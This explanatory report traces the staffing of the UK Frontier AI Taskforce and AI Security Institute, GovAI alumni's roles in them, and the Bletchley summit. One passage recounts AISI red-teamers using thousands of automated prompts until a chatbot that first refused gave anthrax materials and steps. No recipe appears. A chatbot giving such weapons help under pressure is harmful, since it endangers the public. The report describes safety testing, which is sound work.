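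The director, Ollie Ilott, came from the civil service, where he had led the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. His official biography, the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, also lists a research post at the Institute for Government. Hogarth thanked the prime minister for releasing Ilott and admitted that he himself was still learning to speak "civil service". The Taskforce needed Ilott's knowledge of how to get a decision through Whitehall as well as Hogarth's knowledge of investors and AI companies.

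The Taskforce recruited the computer scientist Yarin Gal as its research director. He led a machine learning group at Oxford and remained an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, worked with the Taskforce while it planned its research before the summit.

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher Hogarth found at DSIT, did some of the first hiring with him. Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and a researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. His doctorate was at Cambridge, and at DSIT he advised the technology secretary. In a later progress report for the UK Government, Hogarth recalls that a candidate told them in July that they might get some good people, but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, a leading AI safety researcher.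 Irving joined after the Taskforce had become AISI.

In October Hogarth announced that Leung had joined from OpenAI and that Rumman Chowdhury would work with the Taskforce on AI's effects on society. Chowdhury ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and had led an ethics and accountability team at Twitter. That summer she had also led a large public red-teaming event, where people tried to make AI systems misbehave to find their weaknesses.

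### Advisers, partners and staff on loan

The advisory board started with seven members. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Three others worked on national security for the government: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and was helping to prepare the summit for the prime minister.

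Hogarth wanted people who understood AI models to work with people who understood biological and cyber-attacks. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that the Taskforce seemed to be hiring from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that the Taskforce was only eleven weeks old and had put security first because the warnings about it were urgent. He cited Stokes-Lampard as someone from outside AI and security, which only partly addressed the objection. Chowdhury, who joined seven weeks later, was a better example, though Hogarth did not present her appointment as a response to Harding.

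The Taskforce also relied on outside organisations, which could provide working teams before it had built its own. In September Hogarth described work with these partners:

- ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, would help to assess dangerous abilities.
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, would study how AI might help attackers. Heidy Khlaaf would lead the work, having earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex.
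- The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, would connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit.
- The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, would lend its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop tests of AI's social effects.

Hogarth also planned to work with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and with Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton at RAND. By 30 October the taskforce had eleven partners (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The new ones were Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research and OpenMined. Apollo studied whether models might deceive people, and OpenMined built tools for giving researchers controlled access to AI systems. Hogarth doesn't give the value or terms of any contract.

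GovAI was not one of the eleven partners, and Hogarth doesn't mention it in either report. He describes only Siddarth and Huang as being on secondment. GovAI lent staff to DSIT that year, but they may have worked on the summit or elsewhere in the ministry. The Taskforce mostly wanted partners who could test models or build tools for testing them, and GovAI was better known for policy research.

### How Hogarth counted experience

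Hogarth measured the team's growth by its members' total years of experience in frontier AI research, and he promised to hold himself accountable to that figure. He gave headcounts less often, and the ones below come from his evidence to the Lords and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

| Date | Total years of experience | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
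| September 2023 | Over 50 | 10 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | – |
| May 2024 | – | Over 30 |

The total grew nearly seventeenfold in eleven weeks, mainly because it started with one doctoral student. In September Hogarth planned to enlarge the team by "another order of magnitude", or about tenfold. Seven weeks later he reported that its capacity had tripled. The increase from 50 to 150 years is also threefold, so by "capacity" he may just have meant years of experience.

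Ten researchers with about 50 years of experience between them averaged five years each. At that average, the October team would have had 30 members. AISI reported "over 30" technical researchers the following May, which would mean almost no growth in nearly seven months. More likely, the autumn recruits had longer careers than the summer ones, or the October total included people who worked for the Taskforce only part-time.

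Hogarth didn't explain what counted as a year of frontier research. Rajkumar was credited with three years, some of which he may have spent as a student. Gal, who still had a job at Oxford, would have added many years to the total if his whole career counted. A professor working one day a week could therefore raise the total more than several full-time engineers early in their careers.

The measure is also less useful for tracing people from GovAI, because someone who had spent three years studying AI regulation might have been very useful to the Taskforce without adding anything to the total. Leung worked mostly on governance at OpenAI, and Hogarth doesn't say whether he counted that work.

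### A start-up under Treasury rules

The government promised the Taskforce the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's COVID vaccines. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* attributes the Vaccine Taskforce's speed to clear targets, a protected budget, quick approval from ministers and permission to take risks.

The AI Taskforce copied only some of this. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so he could get a minister's attention quickly, and he recalled that his main instruction was to build a research team rapidly. But the Frontier AI Taskforce was legally just a part of DSIT, so he still had to follow the normal rules. The ministry's top civil servant answered for the Taskforce's money, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's.

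He had help with the rules from Ilott, who had come straight from Downing Street. The Taskforce also worked in the same Westminster building as the Treasury, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. Most new government teams start with less access, though neither fact shows that any particular approval came faster. In May 2024, Hogarth wrote that he would leave readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

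Ilott has been no more specific in public. He and Leung write in the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that there was "no playbook" for such an institute.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Lords committee that a separate central group can absorb deep technical expertise quickly but then struggles to spread it through the wider organisation. A separate group suited the Taskforce, which had to show results at a summit within months, even if the rest of government learned less from it.

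### Money and what the Taskforce could offer

Hogarth told the Lords that he had so far spent the Taskforce's money mainly on bringing researchers into government. When Harding remarked that £100 million would buy quite a lot of them, Hogarth said he had ten so far. Ten people on £135,000 each, the top of the range that AISI advertised that November, would cost £1.35 million a year before pensions and other costs, so £100 million could have paid for many more. The Taskforce had plenty of money, but the civil service limited how much it could pay each person.

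According to The Stack, AISI's November adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. DSIT's advert *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) shows how the ministry could pay so much. It offered basic pay of £35,720 to £68,770 plus an allowance of £29,280 to £66,230, which made up nearly half of the salary. It is unclear whether the recruits of summer 2023 had the same arrangement.

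Even these salaries were low for the field. Hogarth said private employers had offered candidates ten times as much. He wrote in October that the Taskforce could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission", because it was building the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the most advanced models.

He also promised researchers the resources they would have at a leading company, but the first recruits had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give the government early access to their models, but a small team in Downing Street was still working out what this meant after the announcement in June, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). At the end of October, Hogarth said that work with the companies to secure that access was continuing. The Taskforce had also helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer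 at Bristol that had not yet been built.

The Taskforce recruited partly through open applications. In October Hogarth directed readers to an online expression-of-interest form and to LinkedIn adverts for senior engineers. He also learned on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that AI researchers had been telling people they knew to join, without the Taskforce asking them to. Such recommendations could have come through GovAI's network too, but the ones he describes came from California.

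### Exemptions from open competition

Government departments could also hire some people without advertising the post. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The permitted exceptions include secondments and temporary appointments.

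Departments can make most appointments by exception themselves, for up to two years, if the job and its salary are below director level. They needed the Civil Service Commission's approval for higher-level or longer appointments, according to the Commission's training slides from a few months before Hogarth arrived (Civil Service Commission, 2023). In the year to spring 2024, departments appointed 6,977 of 98,328 new civil servants by exception, or about 7% (Civil Service Commission, 2024).

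The exception suited the Taskforce well because it wanted scarce specialists for a limited time. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* says that many of the department's recent appointments of this kind were technical staff at AISI. DSIT doesn't appear to have published a figure for the Taskforce in 2023, so the role of exceptions in its initial hiring is an inference from the rules and the later appointments.

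High pay made the exception harder to use, because a research engineer who manages nobody can still earn as much as a director, and the Commission has to approve appointments of that kind. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists an example from April 2025, an AISI research engineer appointed at director level for 24 months.

The Taskforce did its hiring before AISI got a faster way to recruit. In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The two then piloted "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people to agreed types of job, provided it put them through set technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the scheme, which the Commission has since extended to other organisations.

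### Where the 20 named people came from

The table below covers everyone Hogarth names in the two reports as a member, adviser or partner of the Taskforce, including himself. It leaves out ministers and people he only quotes or mentions in passing. Advisers and partners mostly kept their existing jobs, so the third column gives either the previous employer or the main one at the time. The last column uses the three groups from the start, with "none" for people who don't appear to fit any.

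| Person | Part in the Taskforce | Employer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Plural | None |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Prime minister's office | None |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher at DSIT | Cambridge (doctoral student) | None |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford | Oxford academic |
| David Krueger | Researcher before the summit | Cambridge | Co-author |
| Jade Leung | Research team | OpenAI | GovAI alumna |
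| Rumman Chowdhury | Work on social effects | Humane Intelligence | None |
| Divya Siddarth | On secondment | Collective Intelligence Project | Co-author |
| Saffron Huang | On secondment | Collective Intelligence Project | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Université de Montréal and Mila | Co-author |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Alignment Research Center | Co-author |
| Matt Clifford | Advisory board | Entrepreneur First | None |
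| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Civil service | None |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | GCHQ | None |
| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Civil service | None |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | None |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Partner | Trail of Bits | Co-author |
| Jeff Alstott | Partner | RAND | None |
| Christopher Mouton | Partner | RAND | None |
| Dan Hendrycks | Partner | Center for AI Safety | None |

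One of the 20 people (5%) was previously at GovAI. Gal is the only academic from another Oxford department, which brings the total for the university and GovAI to two (10%). Cambridge also has two, Krueger and Rajkumar. Rajkumar isn't counted under Oxford because he became a visiting fellow there after his time in government.

Excluding the board, the partners and the two people on secondment gives a fairer picture of the Taskforce's own staff. Leung is one of the seven people who remain, so the alumni share rises to about 14%, though one person makes a large difference in a group this small. In the September report alone, Hogarth names 18 of the 20, none of whom is a GovAI alumnus. Before Leung arrived, the team had a chair, a director, a research director and ten researchers.

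The five co-authors are a minimum, because a search through every paper by GovAI staff might find more. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, including Siddarth. Bengio, Christiano, Krueger and Khlaaf had each co-written at least one other paper with GovAI staff, and those papers also had 20 or more authors. Counting co-authors raises the number of people on the list with some tie to GovAI or Oxford from two to seven, which is over a third.

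More of the recruits had worked at OpenAI than at GovAI. Leung, Christiano and Khlaaf had all worked at OpenAI, and Hogarth mentions this for each of them. The team wanted to test the most advanced models, so experience at a company that built them was an obvious qualification.

### The staff Hogarth did not name

The count covers senior and well-known people much better than junior ones. In mid-September Hogarth had ten researchers but had named only three people who could have been among them. He described the rest by where they had worked, listing Microsoft, DeepMind, the safety nonprofits Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. GovAI is not on that list, but the list may be incomplete.

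The two reports name almost no policy staff. Ilott is the only member of the Taskforce's own staff whom Hogarth names as a civil servant, though he also thanks a "broader team" that must have written briefings, negotiated with companies and prepared for the summit. Even Nate Burnikell, who was the Taskforce's head of safety according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, appears in neither report. He was a career civil servant who had worked on the COVID response and on housing Ukrainian refugees, so including him would have made the GovAI share slightly smaller.

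Other missing names could raise the share. GovAI's Seasonal Fellows were mostly early in their careers and had trained in policy research, so they were more likely to have taken junior policy jobs than posts the chair would announce publicly. If four of them had joined the Taskforce by October, they could have made up a noticeable part of a small policy team without appearing in the table.

In the October report, Hogarth links to three recent papers by the research team and its partners without listing their authors. The papers' author lists could identify a few more of the researchers but would help little with policy staff, who are rarely named on their work for ministers.

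## Preparing the Bletchley Park summit

In June 2023, the UK announced that it would host an international AI summit in the autumn. Officials had about five months to prepare it, while others in the Taskforce were hiring researchers. According to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), some critics complained that the summit added another process to a crowded field. The government had so far given it only a broad purpose, to consider the risks of AI and discuss how countries could reduce them together.

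Before the November summit, officials had to draw up a guest list and an agenda, write background papers, persuade AI companies to take part and negotiate a text that rival governments would sign. This policy and diplomatic work suited people from GovAI better than testing models did.

### Who ran the preparations

Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit were Matt Clifford, a start-up investor and vice chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat. A summit team at DSIT supported them. Neither man appears to have held a post at GovAI.

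Matt Clifford shared the government's objectives on 10 September, according to *On the UK Summit*, an online round-up of commentary on the event. There were five:

- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need to act on them;
- a process for continuing the international work afterwards;
- safety measures for individual organisations;
- areas where countries could collaborate on safety;
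- examples of the good that safe AI could do around the world.

The summit's agenda was broader than the word "frontier" suggests. The programme in *The UK AI Safety Summit tomorrow* lists one roundtable on the loss of human control over very advanced AI and another on election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. The second partly met an objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The institute wanted the summit to define safety broadly enough to cover the full range of harms from AI, and argued that measures such as testing systems before release would help with many of them at once.

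Negotiators struck a similar balance in the Bletchley Declaration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the declaration particularly emphasised frontier risks, such as misuse and loss of control, but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The declaration was a statement of intent, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, which probably made it easier for governments with very different AI policies to sign. Sunak had already announced AISI in a speech on 26 October, so the UK's main initiative didn't depend on the negotiations.

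### What GovAI recommended in July

GovAI's best-documented contribution is a blog post that Garfinkel and Heim published on 10 July, two months before Matt Clifford shared the summit's objectives. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* drew on a small expert workshop that GovAI had organised without government involvement. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

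Garfinkel and Heim grouped the suggestions into six possible outcomes. The table compares these with what happened, based mostly on *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, in which Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues looked back on the Bletchley summit and judged it "largely a success".

| Outcome suggested in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| Joint statements by governments, at least acknowledging extreme safety risks as a global priority | 29 governments, including the US, China and the EU, signed the Bletchley Declaration |
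| First steps towards new international institutions | Governments agreed to support a scientific report; whether new institutions were needed remained an open question |
| Publicity for UK policies, such as model evaluation, licensing and guidance for companies | The UK launched AISI and published guidance on safety practices; the later post mentions no licensing regime |
| Commitments from AI companies | Seven companies published reports on their safety practices |
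| Greater awareness of AI risks | Some progress, but the subject was still new to most participants |
| Annual summits and further talks | South Korea hosted a summit in May 2024 and France another in February 2025 |

The closest matches are poor evidence of influence, because most international summits end with a joint statement and a promise to meet again, and the government had already said in June that it wanted countries to develop a shared approach.

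More unusual proposals would be better evidence, but most of these were not adopted in 2023. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that companies might agree to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause development if a model produced certain test results. Neither commitment is among the results in the later post. Garfinkel and colleagues were still asking for explicit company commitments at the next summit, in Seoul, where companies did make some.

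Workshop participants disagreed about whether to invite China. Several thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in useful talks, since the OECD and the G7 would leave it out. They argued that China would more readily accept rules it had helped to write, and that its own AI policy might soon become harder to influence. Fynn Heide, a GovAI Research Scholar who studied Chinese AI policy, let Garfinkel and Heim name him as the source of the claim that the summit could influence China for the better.

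One participant disagreed, because Chinese officials might make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim added that other countries might lose enthusiasm and people might speak less freely about some topics. They suggested asking other likely participants before deciding.

China attended the summit and signed the declaration, but people outside GovAI had also called for its attendance. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote in *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (UKTN, 2023) that China should attend, although he expected its presence to take military uses of AI off the agenda.

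Other AI policy groups were also advising officials. *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, from the London think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes a couple of months of conversations inside and outside government about what the summit should achieve. GovAI lists Jess Whittlestone, who advises the think tank on AI policy, as an affiliate, and in 2023 she co-wrote a GovAI post proposing that the UK set up a way for AI developers to share information. When people in a small field write together and talk to the same officials, it is very hard to tell where an idea began.

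GovAI may also have taken ideas from the government. Matt Clifford's objectives included a "forward process" for international collaboration, a phrase that doesn't appear in the July post. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend several "forward processes" in their advice for the second summit, though they may have borrowed only the term.

### Memos, remarks and background papers

GovAI's memos to UK officials could have had more effect than a public post, because officials may have asked for them and could have read them before making decisions. GovAI hasn't said what the memos covered or who received them. It also says it "offered remarks at the summit itself", but doesn't name the speaker. The remarks show that the organisers thought GovAI worth hearing, but by then the agenda was fixed and governments had negotiated the declaration.

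There is little sign that GovAI staff wrote the government's background papers. The outputs GovAI lists for 2023 and early 2024 include no government papers for the summit. GovAI would probably have listed one, since it mentions much smaller successes, such as a citation of *Frontier AI Regulation* in the interim version of the scientific report that followed the summit. Its researchers could still have commented on drafts.

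Any indirect influence is most likely to appear in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, the guidance on company practices that the government prepared for the summit. GovAI researchers had surveyed experts from companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what developers of advanced AI should do, and found a lot of agreement. According to GovAI, the results circulated widely among policymakers in the UK and the EU. The survey would have been useful to the guidance's drafters, but GovAI doesn't claim that they used it.

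### Ben Clifford's work on both sides

Ben Clifford (not Matt Clifford) is the only person whose biography in GovAI's report for 2023 mentions work on the summit. He had studied philosophy at Warwick and worked in product management, and GovAI mentions no earlier job in government. At GovAI he wrote a guide to current techniques for preventing AI misuse. His biography mentions his work on the summit and AISI in only one clause, so it isn't clear what he did or how long it took.

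At the summit, governments agreed to support a report on the science of AI risks. This became his next project, the International Scientific Report (later renamed the International AI Safety Report). He was one of its project managers. Jonathan Barry, who worked on it from Mila in Montreal, was another, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

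Clifford seems to have kept roles at both GovAI and AISI. GovAI still listed him as a Research Scholar in May 2024. The full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, lists him among the AISI staff who supported it. That month GovAI also published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues), which gave advice on the coming Paris summit, where Bengio was due to present the report. This overlap makes it more likely that Clifford was on secondment.

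He was also an author of GovAI's advice for the Seoul summit, which recommended presenting the report's early findings there and updating it regularly, perhaps once a year. Both happened. Unlike the July post, this advice had an author who worked on the report, so its ideas could easily have reached the government through him. But the government may already have planned both steps. Clifford and his colleagues don't mention his role in the report, though he may not have taken it on yet.

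### Who wrote the scientific report and who ran it

The UK Government says it commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and gave him a secretariat at AISI for operational support. Bengio and the writers decided what went into the report. A panel of experts, most of them nominated by the participating governments, and a group of senior academics gave feedback. Hogarth (2024) announced the principles for this work in *Third progress report* in February, and the interim report followed in May, six months after the summit.

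Bengio (2024) says in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the UK agreed to give the writers complete independence. Clifford and others in the secretariat could help the project meet its deadlines but had no formal say over its conclusions, which matters when judging GovAI's part.

The table includes GovAI staff and alumni, whatever employer the report lists for them. It may be missing some alumni because the report doesn't list writers' earlier jobs.

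| Edition | GovAI staff and alumni among the writers | GovAI alumni among AISI's secretariat staff |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | None identified | Names not published, but Clifford was a project manager |
| First full report, January 2025 | Ben Garfinkel, Sam Manning, Elizabeth Seger | Ben Clifford, Claire Dennis |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Ben Bucknall, Sam Manning, Elizabeth Seger | None identified |

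For the January 2025 edition of the report, two of the eight AISI staff in the secretariat and three of the 28 members of the writing group were from GovAI. GovAI's claim that the report drew on its researchers' expertise is true, but 96 experts contributed to that edition, so dozens of other institutions could make the same claim.

Manning is the only person listed under GovAI in the January 2025 list. Garfinkel was GovAI's director at the time but appears under the University of Oxford, and Seger, a former Research Scholar, appears under the think tank Demos. Bucknall, who led a chapter of the 2026 report, had been a Research Scholar in 2024 and also appears under Oxford. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, is a GovAI affiliate, so he is not included in the count.

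GovAI also had a smaller role as a reviewer. Bengio thanked it and four other UK organisations, including AISI, in the interim report, and it was among the civil society groups that reviewed both full reports.

Claire Dennis, the former US diplomat, was a Research Scholar at GovAI before she joined AISI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024) lists her as AISI's Strategy Lead for the report. The newsletter mentions her in a passage about researchers seconded to government bodies, so she may have been seconded too, though it says only that she "joined" AISI.

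Bengio chaired the report, Daniel Privitera was its lead writer, and Dennis was one of several people in the secretariat. ERA, the Cambridge fellowship she had completed in 2023, overstates her role by saying she "led" the report while at GovAI. She was also an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, so three organisations could mention her work on the report when describing their own influence.

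Both GovAI scholars later left the secretariat. Clifford had gone by October 2025, when the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* was published, and Dennis had gone by the second update a month later. Dennis now works at Microsoft. The UK government had promised to keep running the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home, and AISI had nine people working on it in February 2026. Three of them, Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant, had worked on the first full report with Clifford and Dennis.

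## Who has led the AI Safety Institute, and where they came from

Ben Clifford and Claire Dennis held supporting posts at AISI, while Jade Leung was its chief technology officer for nearly three years. In the last of those years, she also advised the prime minister on AI. No other GovAI alumnus appears to have joined AISI's senior leadership, so any claim that GovAI trained the people who ran the institute depends on her career alone.

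### Leung's years at Oxford

Leung was a Rhodes scholar and finished a doctorate in AI governance in 2019, according to OECD's *Jade Leung*. Her thesis was on who will govern AI. While still working on it, she joined the Governance of AI Program, GovAI's predecessor at FHI, where she became the first head of research and partnerships. She held that post for over two years, according to Capacity's *Ex-OpenAI exec named UK Prime Minister’s new AI advisor*.

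In an interview with the University of Oxford when she was a doctoral student, she said her main interest was private firms as "governance actors", meaning companies that make the rules for a technology as well as following them. She argued that a few multinational companies were developing and deploying AI, so they were making the main decisions about its effects on the world. In her view, regulation, legislation and international institutions run by states were "poorly equipped" to govern something partly beyond their control. She also saw an opportunity for companies to lead a new kind of governance that would keep up with the technology and draw on better technical knowledge.

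It is a slightly odd starting point for someone who later helped build a government institute. But if companies have most of the knowledge, a government that wants a say must get that knowledge from them or develop its own. AISI does both, relying on companies for access to models before release and employing its own researchers to test them.

Leung seems to have become less confident that companies could take the lead. In 2023 she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which favoured government regulation, though it had so many co-authors that it may not match her own position exactly.

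In the same interview she said Oxford's advantage was its constant contact with governments, companies and civil society, which gave researchers "routes to create real-world impact". She was head of partnerships, so she was partly describing her own job, but later GovAI fellows also valued the contacts they made there.

GovAI's *Jade Leung* credits her with helping to co-found and lead the organisation. That experience may have prepared her for AISI better than her doctorate did. GovAI began as a small research group inside a large, slow institution and had to recruit for a field that barely existed, much like the Taskforce when she joined it.

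### What she learned at OpenAI

Leung spent just under three years at OpenAI, first as a governance and policy adviser and then as governance lead. Hogarth announced that she had joined the Taskforce in October 2023, so she must have started at OpenAI around the beginning of 2021. She therefore probably left GovAI before it left the university in June 2021, and the label "former Oxford University researcher" is accurate. She was also a partner at Apollo Projects, an investment fund unconnected with Apollo Research, the Taskforce's partner.

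Her publications are the best public guide to her work. GovAI lists three: *Frontier AI Regulation*, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, and the AI chapter of *Futureproof*, which was written for Britain and which GovAI classes as policy advice. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* came out in 2023, while she was at OpenAI. It starts by observing that the usual ways of building general-purpose AI produce harmful abilities along with useful ones, and that further progress could bring abilities that pose extreme risks. Within months, the Taskforce was hiring people to test for such abilities.

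Someone who has led governance at an AI company is likely to know when a decision to release a model can still change, which teams hold the relevant test results, and what the company would be reluctant to share. Leung could hardly have learned this at Oxford, and it would have been useful to the Taskforce straight away because the government was still negotiating access to the companies' models when she joined.

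The government and the press have mostly presented her as a recruit from OpenAI. Hogarth did so in 2023, as did the trade magazine Civil Service World in the headline *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). The AI Security Institute mentions on its list of leaders that she led OpenAI's governance team, but omits GovAI.

OpenAI had hired her to work on governance, though, and she had learned the subject at Oxford, so GovAI did contribute to her AISI post, but indirectly. It is harder to say how much GovAI added to the doctorate, since she did both largely at the same time.

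### What a chief technology officer does at AISI

Much of Leung's job as AISI's chief technology officer seems to have been choosing what to study and assembling the people to do it. AISI has not published a job description for the post, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build its "technical research capability and programme of work".

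That programme became very broad. AISI's researchers now study:

- how much AI can help someone carry out a cyber-attack;
- how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse;
- whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how people could control a system that doesn't;
- whether systems can do AI research or copy themselves without help;
- how AI could influence people's views, and how society could cope with its wide adoption.

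Xander Davies, a computer scientist who came to AISI after Harvard, leads a team that tests whether chatbots will give out dangerous information. A New York Times report from May 2026, which The Indian Express reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes four AISI experts on the team trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but it provided a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe after they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts.

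Leung's training was relevant to the decisions around a test like this, such as whether biological weapons matter more than other dangers, who should see the results, and what to ask the company to fix. But writing the algorithm takes experience in machine learning, which people don't get from a doctorate in international relations or a job in governance. Judging a failed attack takes the same experience, because a chatbot that keeps refusing may be safe or may only have faced a weak test.

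Other people led AISI's technical research. Yarin Gal was already research director when Leung arrived. Geoffrey Irving joined in 2024 and was research director, then chief scientist. He recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he describes advising on both technical research and policy, so AISI didn't strictly separate the two.

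AISI has put other people without a machine learning background in charge of researchers. Nate Burnikell, the career civil servant who was the Taskforce's head of safety, later became deputy director of AISI's Research Unit. There he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government. Konstantin Sietzy, another deputy director, leads a unit that evaluates AI's effects on society. He spent nearly ten years at the consultancy McKinsey working on health security and pandemics, then worked briefly with the EU's AI Office, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*.

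These appointments make Leung's technical post less surprising. They also weaken the case that AISI needed someone from GovAI to hold it, since people from the civil service and McKinsey could run research teams too. Leung's advantage was that she had studied AI governance for years before most officials had heard of it.

### Adviser to two prime ministers

On 15 August 2025 the government made Leung the prime minister's AI adviser. She replaced Matt Clifford, reported directly to Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025).

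Her new job had a wider scope than AISI's work. She was to help Britain benefit from very powerful AI as well as prepare for its effects, and economic growth was central to the government's plans. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Little of this work concerned AI safety, and none of it obviously drew on her doctorate.

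Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer on 20 July 2026 and immediately broke up DSIT, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Hogarth, still AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random.

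Leung kept both posts for Burnham's first ten weeks. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that she would give them up at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI, security adviser to the AI Taskforce and a part-time visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

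The AI Taskforce that she now advises is a new body, separate from the 2023 Taskforce despite the similar name. Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce and then AISI, leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Two of the people who ran the original Taskforce are therefore working together again.

### AISI's leaders from 2023 to 2026

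The table covers the chair, the directors and the other senior leaders AISI has named, including those who began at the Taskforce. The last column lists posts they held at GovAI or the university before taking their AISI role, but not degrees or co-authored papers.

| Leader | Role | Dates | Previous post | Post at GovAI or Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Since June 2023 | Investor at Plural | – |
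| Ollie Ilott | Director | 2023 to autumn 2025 | Head of the prime minister's domestic private office | – |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | From 2023; not listed in late 2026 | Associate professor, Oxford | Oxford academic |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair | Joined October 2023; vice-chair since autumn 2026 | Governance lead, OpenAI | GovAI alumna |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | From 2024; not listed in late 2026 | Research team leader, DeepMind | – |
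| Christopher Summerfield | Research director | In post in late 2026 | Head of a neuroscience lab, Oxford | Oxford academic |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer, GCHQ | – |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Since August 2026 | Investment and AI adviser, DSIT | Visiting fellow, Oxford |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Since August 2026 | Deputy director, AISI | – |
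| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | In post in late 2026 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | – |

One of the ten leaders is a GovAI alumna. Gal and Summerfield bring the number with a GovAI or Oxford academic background to three, and de Zoete would be a fourth if a visiting fellowship counted.

None of AISI's three directors came from GovAI, and each was working for the government just before his appointment. Ilott was a civil servant. Beaumont had been in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, which interpreted his appointment as a sign that AISI was concentrating on national security. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says he had led an AI research lab, so he probably understood the technical work better than most senior officials.

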